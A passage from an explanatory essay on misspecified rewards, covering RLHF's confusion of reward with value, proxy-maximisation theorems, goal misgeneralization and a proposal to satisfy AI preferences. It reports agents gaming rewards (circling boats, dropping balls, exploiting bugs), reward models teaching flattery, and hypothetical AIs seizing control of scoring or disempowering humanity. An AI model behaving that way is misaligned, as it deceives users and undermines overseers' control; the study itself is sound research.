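The theorem shows that for any degree of confusion, there is an environment in which it is disastrous. But in any fixed version of the model where landing fish is the best policy, a slight enough confusion, such as the 1 percent in the table, does no harm. The angler can tolerate a β of up to roughly ε + 1/M.

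Two properties of the environment make the agent so sensitive. First, high-reward states are hard to visit often. If a fish bit every 10 minutes instead of every 100, the angler would go wrong only when β reached about 12 percent. Second, some high-value states are easy to stay in but give much less reward than the average. If the reward for holding a fish were 0.9 a minute instead of −1, an agent that held one forever would average 0.9 when the best possible average was 0.99, a small loss.

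The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, because the rewards of those systems are unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind. The claim that the same two properties are dangerous in more complicated environments is therefore a plausible conjecture supported by examples.

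### How people's choices produce the confusion

Developers often have a program learn the reward from people's choices, because a reward is hard to specify directly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the standard method. A person watches pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip. The program then looks for rewards that would explain these choices, assuming that the person tends to pick the clip with the higher total reward. If one clip's total is higher by 1, the predicted chance that the person picks it is about 73 percent. Developers have used versions of this method to fine-tune language models, including ChatGPT.

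But people also look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who only wants to win at chess. This person will often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes winning more likely. If the program assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, it will learn a reward for capturing queens.

Suppose someone compares two clips of the angler that both start with an empty line, and a fish bites in only one. The person picks that clip because they expect the angler to land the fish. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps like these, the standard method learns the value instead of the reward, so β is 1. Their model then gives the worst possible result almost whenever a fish is worth landing. With a 1 percent chance of a bite, M only has to be above about 1.01.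 Longer clips show more of the actual rewards, so the method learns a mixture of the two. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but their proof covers only single steps.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* had already reported the effect as an advantage. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The paper suggests this was because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward, so the agents got useful feedback earlier. These robots could earn reward at every step for things like speed, so they had no rare reward to give up, which may be why the confusion did them no harm.

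### Judging decisions instead of prospects

The standard method may do less damage if people judge how well an agent acted. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people compare clips by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best the agent could have done. The method then learns approximately the "advantage" of each action, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Landing a hooked fish has an advantage of 0, while holding it for another minute has one of −1.97, because the effort subtracts 1 and the wasted minute was worth 0.97. An agent that treats these numbers as its reward gains nothing by holding on. Knox and colleagues prove that if the advantages are exactly right, the agent's best policies are the same as under the true reward.

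They connect this result to a 1999 method for giving agents hints safely, which rewards progress and takes the reward back when the progress is undone. The angler would get an extra reward of 97 when a fish bites and 2 more for landing it, then lose 99 on going back to waiting. These amounts cancel out over each cycle, and holding a fish earns no extra reward.

In practice, training only approximates the advantages. If an error gives some loop of actions a positive total advantage, an agent may repeat that loop forever instead of finishing its task. People may also be wrong about which decisions are good. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a robot that has to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right may prefer clips in which it heads left. A program built on the assumption that this person understands the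 grid will infer that they want the robot to go left.

Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn the rewards within a clip together with the value of the state in which it ends. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid, although one believed it could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared goal fairly accurately from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the robot's prospects were then equal. The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumed, but real people may not. Marklund and colleagues suspect that perfectly separating rewards from state values may be too difficult, and their theorem shows that even a little remaining confusion can cause serious harm.

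### Ladders, dropped balls and too many keys

Designers have also made this mistake in rewards they wrote by hand. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets, and never finished the lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, circled the destination without reaching it.

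*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes two agents trained with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because its learned reward function gave it a high reward for being on the ladder. In Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him.

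Marklund and colleagues take the ladder as a sign that the learned reward conflated reward and value. But in most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program chose between the clips by counting points, so its choices didn't reflect what might happen after a clip ended. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the failure to slightly mistimed rewards, which would have a similar effect, since an agent rewarded a little too early is rewarded for being about to succeed. They also found that such failures persisted only when they stopped updating the learned reward and trained a new agent on it. When labelling continued during training, new labels corrected the problem.

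The runs with human labellers are better evidence that looking ahead can do harm. Ibarz and colleagues told the labellers to judge only what they could see in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. Hitting the ball and staying alive are both means to a high score. In Beamrider, though, human labels worked better than the program's, probably because they gave the agent useful hints.

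An agent can learn to pursue a means as an end even if its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. The researchers then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. It usually collected all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

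This agent did poorly by the reward that trained it but did well at collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests. In the training mazes, the two goals rarely called for different behaviour.

### Does broader training prevent it?

Thorstad accepts that agents will sometimes learn the wrong goal, but argues that such mistakes become rarer and less serious as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. The key collector was a very simple agent, whereas a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can easily explain why it makes no sense to hoard keys and ignore chests. GPT-4o rejected this strategy when Thorstad suggested it.

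Langosco and colleagues' results support the point about variety. In another game, they put a coin at the right-hand end of every training level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go after it.

GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence because a model can explain the right strategy and still not follow it, as the GPT-4o mini king did in Borah's experiment.

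Variety also helps only if the reward is correct. The chests game gave no reward for keys, so training on mazes with surplus keys could have corrected the agent's mistake. But if an agent is rewarded for holding a fish on the line, practising on more rivers will make it better at holding on without teaching it to land the fish. Thorstad's separate answer to wrong rewards is that language models understand what people mean even when the instructions are poor. This is a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from a model given a badly worded task, but it is less reassuring when training has rewarded the wrong thing, because training can change what a model does without changing what it understands.

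Continuing to give feedback during training is a more direct remedy, and it corrected the Atari agents. But feedback can only correct mistakes that the labellers recognise, and in Pong the labellers were rewarding the means.

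## What is lost when the proxy does not need it

Suppose a brewery protects everything its beer depends on. The spring is clean, the workers are healthy and the customers keep buying. The village also has an orchard, a school and a Sunday market, which do nothing for the beer. If they take up land or workers that could produce more beer, the brewery has a reason to get rid of them, and the preservation argument gives it no reason to keep them.

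How much the villagers lose depends on how much of what they value is useless for brewing, and on whether the brewery values any of it for its own sake.

### When everything competes for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but a state with more of any attribute takes more resources, and states that need more than a fixed amount are impossible. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The human gives the robot a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can be.

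They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. To see why, suppose the orchard were still above its lower bound. The robot could shrink it a little and use the freed resources for something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so that state can't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the proxy is revenue plus engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero. An agent maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and lets diversity and well-being fall to zero,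 for a total of 14.1. If the site had started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, its total would have fallen from 18 to 14.1. In their own runs, optimising for any two of the four eventually left the designer worse off.

They acknowledge that having the omitted attributes at their lower bounds may not be bad in itself. People might care very little about them, or the attributes might already have been low.

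### Happiness and beauty

Neth gives an example in which the same proxy can do harm or good. People care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, so true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The proxy counts only happiness.

| Beauty | Most happiness possible | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
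| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The best state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty. An agent that maximises happiness ends up with no beauty, and giving up the last unit of beauty gains it less than 0.08 units of happiness.

If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility is 6 and some resources are unused. The agent can raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which brings true utility to 6.58. After that, it can raise happiness further only by giving up beauty, and true utility falls to 4.25, leaving people worse off than they would have been without the agent.

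If the world starts at (2, 2), true utility is only 4. The agent can double happiness without changing beauty, which raises true utility to 6. It then trades beauty away until it reaches the same final state as before. This time people end up slightly better off than they started, though they lose most of what they had gained.

People would do much better if they stopped the agent when true utility began to fall. Neth considers this a plausible strategy, especially in public policy. But people would have to notice the decline even though they can't measure everything they care about, and the damage may show up late. They would also have to know that the agent is the cause, and the agent would have to let them switch it off.

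### When does maximising a proxy do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of true utility, the states that are at least that good and within the resource limit must form a compact set when the lower bounds on attributes are ignored. A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. The agent will then push true utility as low as you like, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −100, Neth's agent would let it fall that far to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32.

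Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The condition holds in the example of happiness and beauty, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain from the agent's work because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem describes only what would happen if the lower bound were low enough.

The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. If true utility can never be less than 0, then every feasible state has utility of at least 0, including states with beauty at minus a million or minus a billion, so the set of such states is unbounded. Neth maps x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The condition now fails, but the agent still ends up in the same bad state.

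The first of his two proposed replacements, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound in any state that is best by the true standard. If this condition holds, an agent that drives all the omitted features to their lower bounds can't reach a best state. The condition holds for happiness and beauty, but it can fail. Suppose x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. The best state has no x, so maximising y alone also maximises true utility.

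Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its lower bound now, and that every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. This holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, and fails at (2, 2). For worlds that start with equal amounts of both, it holds only above about 2.12 of each. When Actual Balance holds, the agent eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

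Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. It says that any state with the omitted features at their lower bounds is worse than today's. If we already know that the agent will drive those features to their lower bounds, this is nearly the same as saying that the agent does harm. But we can still use the condition to decide what to ask. The villagers don't need a formula for true utility to judge whether any possible amount of beer would make up for having no school at all. Neth points out that Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, and that Minimal Balance doesn't even need that, as long as some state is best.

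He also measures the loss from using the proxy. In the example, the best possible state is worth 6.64 and the agent's final state 4.25, so learning to measure beauty and including it would be worth up to about 2.4. The theorem covers only where the process ends, so it doesn't show how quickly the harm arrives.

### When the proxy needs some of the other features

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, so no attribute can help to produce another. The model therefore has no background conditions. A real brewery depends on its spring, so neglecting the spring would free ten workers but stop all beer production.

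Their paper opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. But Midas had to be alive to touch things, so even if he had wanted only to make as much gold as possible over the years, he would have had a reason to make sure he could still eat. The model leaves out this kind of reason.

Adding dependence to the model protects the features the proxy needs, but not the rest. Suppose the valley has 100 workers, of whom 45 brew, 5 look after the spring and 50 teach at the school. If the brewery takes control of all the workers, it will assign 90 to brewing and 10 to the spring, as in the earlier example. It will close the school, because it can always make more beer by moving another teacher. By the same formula as before, output doubles from about 36 to 72, and the spring gets twice as much care.

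If brewers had to be able to read, the brewery would keep as much schooling as brewing required, which might be much less than the villagers wanted.

Some things the proxy doesn't need survive as by-products. The trout in the stream benefit when the brewery keeps the spring clean, even though the brewery doesn't care about them. Wang and Huang (2026) argue similarly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that when an AI system's effort improves something the evaluation measures, it may also improve something the evaluation doesn't. For example, better reasoning can make an answer more accurate and more coherent. They think this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't eliminate it.

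When an agent pursues a proxy, a by-product is safe only as long as the agent's best way of getting the proxy also produces it. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in an Atari game and rewarded them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The reward left out the game's score, which was the true standard. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points because the plane passed more checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. They got a high reward for staying alive without shooting, but the plane passed no checkpoints.

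### How wrong do the weights have to be?

A brewery that places no value on the school will close it if doing so lets it produce one more barrel. Many agents may instead care about everything people care about, but in the wrong proportions.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that this can also end badly. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another, there is a proxy that increases with every attribute and is highest in exactly that state. So if people would hate even one of these states, some proxy that includes all their values would still take them there. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. Some proxies lead it to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as possible. A real restaurant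 would have some protection, since dissatisfied customers stop coming, but the example doesn't include this.

The theorem shows that a complete list of values isn't enough to make an agent safe. It allows any proxy that increases with each attribute, however absurd its trade-offs, so it doesn't show that a small error is dangerous. Cross and colleagues also stress that they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

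If the agent's only error is in its weights, the loss is limited. Suppose true utility is a weighted sum of several goods, none of which can be negative, and the agent's weight for each good is between 1 and k times the correct one. Its score for any plan is then between 1 and k times the plan's true utility. The plan it chooses scores at least as high as the best plan, so its true utility is at least 1/k of the best possible. If the agent overweights some goods by up to 10 percent, people lose at most about 9 percent of the best possible utility. If it overweights them by up to a factor of ten, they can lose as much as 90 percent.

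This limit doesn't hold if some of the terms are harms. Suppose a plan produces benefits of 100 and harms of 101. People would rather do nothing, but an agent that overweights the benefits by 2 percent will carry out the plan. The net loss is only 1, but an agent that can repeat the plan a billion times will cause a loss of a billion.

The actual loss also depends on which combinations are possible. Cross and colleagues give the example of people who value 2a + b and an agent that values a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 10, people would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them, but the agent chooses 10 of b, worth 10 to them. If the squares of a and b can add up to at most 100, the agent gives up only some of a, and people lose 20 percent of the value they could have had. If a and b can each reach 10 independently, the agent raises both to 10 and people lose nothing.

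An agent may also give weight to something worthless. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward for a language model as a weighted average of how acceptable an answer really is and some spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature is flattery, with a weight of 20 percent. An honest answer that is 90 percent acceptable gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A fully flattering answer that is only 70 percent acceptable gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76, so the model learns to flatter. If both features are on a scale from 0 to 1, these weights limit the loss of acceptability from flattery to 0.25.

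### Linear values and diminishing returns

Getting the weights slightly wrong matters much more if the agent also ignores diminishing returns. Suppose a valley has 100 acres to divide between hops and woodland.

First, suppose people's values are linear, so the hundredth acre of anything is worth as much as the first. An acre of hops is worth 1 and an acre of woodland 1.05. An agent that overvalues hops by 10 percent will replace all the woodland with hops, when people would have wanted no hops at all. But people lose only about 5 percent of the value, because the two uses are worth nearly the same.

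Most people would probably want some of each. Suppose their true utility is √h + √w, where h and w are the acres of hops and woodland, so each extra acre of either matters less than the one before. The best division is 50 acres of each, which gives a utility of 14.1. The table compares an agent that values every acre of hops equally with one that recognises diminishing returns. Both give woodland its correct weight of 1.

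| Agent's weight on hops | Linear agent: acres of hops | True utility | Agent with diminishing returns: acres of hops | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100 | 10.0 | 55 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.0 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 99 | 10.9 |

The linear agent does as much damage with an error of 10 percent as with an error of 900 percent. If the other agent gives hops twice their proper weight, people lose only about 5 percent. If people needed at least some of both, so that true utility was √(h × w), the linear agent would destroy everything of value with the same 10 percent error.

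Wang and Huang's model assumes diminishing returns. An agent divides its effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. Training has also given it some concern for what people really want. If the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on this concern, and all qualities are equally important, a measured quality gets a weight of 1 and an unmeasured one 0.5. With one quality of each kind and square roots as above, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the measured quality and 20 percent on the unmeasured one. If its behaviour depends 90 percent on the evaluation, the split is 99 to 1.

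They prove that such an agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured quality than people would want, and typically puts in less. It abandons a quality entirely only if the first bit of effort there is worth less to the agent than the same effort spent elsewhere. A little concern for a neglected value can therefore save some of it, provided small amounts count for a lot.

### What the experiments of 2022 showed

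Pan and colleagues trained networks that are small by today's standards on nine flawed rewards and scored them by the true reward. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Four of the flawed rewards gave the wrong weights to parts of the true reward, and only one of these led larger networks to do worse. The other five replaced or left out part of the true reward, or measured it over too small an area, and four of these led larger networks to do worse.

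This fits the idea that omitting a value is usually worse than misweighting it, though nine cases are too few to be confident. The experiments also varied the agent's abilities, not the size of the error, so we can't learn from them how large an error is safe.

One of the harmful omissions was in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the reward counted the patient's health risk but not the cost of care. Larger networks lowered the risk more than smaller ones but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, avoiding one emergency visit saved $1,350, enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall than the smaller network's.

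The one misweighting that did harm was too small a penalty for changing lanes. Smaller networks trained with this penalty behaved well and showed little sign of a problem, but once the network reached a certain size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped.

Pan and colleagues also collected traffic agents to test ways of detecting bad behaviour. One of the researchers judged 7 of 10 agents with misweighted rewards to be problematic on a road with merging traffic, and 9 of 12 where the road narrowed. Misweighting could therefore produce many bad agents in these simulations, but the counts aren't general failure rates, because the researcher judged each agent relative to others and the team left out ambiguous cases.

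### Slightly too much green tea

Thorstad uses a similar distinction to argue that misaligned AI need not be catastrophic. An AI system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that hardly seems a reason to expect it to overthrow humanity. He describes two much more serious kinds of misalignment. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing control of their future. In rapid swamping, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

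Suppose that a cup of tea is worth 1 and disempowering humanity is as bad as losing a trillion cups. An agent that values a cup at 1.01 would disempower humanity for about 990 billion cups, when it should require a trillion. An agent that values cups correctly but gives disempowerment a weight of only a million would do it for just over a million cups, which is catastrophic underweighting. An agent that weighs disempowerment correctly but values each cup at 1,000 would do it for just over a billion cups, which is rapid swamping if it can produce that many.

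A pure proxy-maximiser gives disempowerment no weight, which makes it an extreme case of catastrophic underweighting. Thorstad doubts that real systems will be like this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that goal, it refused to give people tumours and said that the aim was to reduce suffering. Like its answer about hoarding keys, this reply is only limited evidence of what the model would do.

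Thorstad is right that a small error in a weight is usually harmless, but an error can be small over the range where people test an agent and enormous beyond it. Suppose the first billion extra cups of tea are worth nearly 1 each to people, but no amount of extra tea is worth more than 2 billion in total. An agent that values every cup at 1.01 will agree with people almost exactly in any ordinary situation. If it becomes able to produce 2 trillion cups, it will value them at 2.02 trillion, while people value them at 2 billion at most. It will then disempower humanity to get them, even though it weighs that loss correctly.

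This agent would look slightly misaligned to anyone who tested it on a few million cups. It doesn't follow that trained systems will value things this way, and an argument for catastrophe would have to show that they do. But an agent that really maximises a total, such as profit or barrels of beer, has by definition values that are linear in that total.

### Wants that an agent can satisfy

The opposite of a linear preference is a satiable one, where having more makes no difference beyond a certain level. Hunger is roughly like this. Suppose the agent in Neth's example wants happiness to reach 3 and doesn't care about any more. If the world starts at (3, 3), the agent already has what it wants and has no reason to reduce beauty. If it starts at (2, 2), the agent can raise happiness to 3 and leave beauty at 2, for a true utility of 5 instead of 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't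 apply because it assumes that the robot always wants more.

A satisfied agent still has no reason to protect beauty. If the easiest way to raise happiness to 3 also destroyed beauty, the agent would choose it. But the agent has no use for resources beyond what it needs to reach 3.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers satisfy unintended wants that training may leave in an AI system, where this is easy to do. For example, an AI might want high scores. If it can get them only by cheating or by seizing control of the scoring, developers have created a conflict they could have avoided. Under the proposal, developers would give the AI nearly everything of this kind it wants, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

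Suppose an AI can score between 0 and 1 on a task. If it tries to seize control, it gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it expects 0.4 from honest work, it will try to seize control when its chance of success is above 40 percent. If developers promise it 0.99 for cooperating, and it is 90 percent sure they will keep their word, it will try only when its chance is above about 89 percent. The promise makes a large difference for an AI that probably couldn't win, but much less for one that almost certainly could. Redwood Research accepts that the method won't hold back AI systems vastly more powerful than people.

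Developers must also be able to satisfy the AI's want completely. Cohen's agent could get a reward of at most 1 per step, but it could always use more guards to protect its future rewards. The proposal works best for an AI that cares only about its score on the present task, because developers can then give it everything it wants each time.

Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. They could offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, and raise the payment until the AI prefers the payment to the gamble. In a simple test of this method, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. In one of two conversations it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for doing the task well, and in the other it refused to choose.

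A satisfied AI might also put less effort into its work if wanting a high score was what kept it trying after repeated failures. Training could restore the effort but might make the AI harder to satisfy.

The more serious danger is that the AI also has a desire nobody can satisfy. Suppose 90 percent of its motivation is a desire for high scores and 10 percent is a desire for as much power as possible. While it is earning scores, the desire for power has little influence on what it does. Once developers guarantee the scores, the AI has little left to pursue except power, though it still has a reason to avoid getting caught and losing its guaranteed scores.
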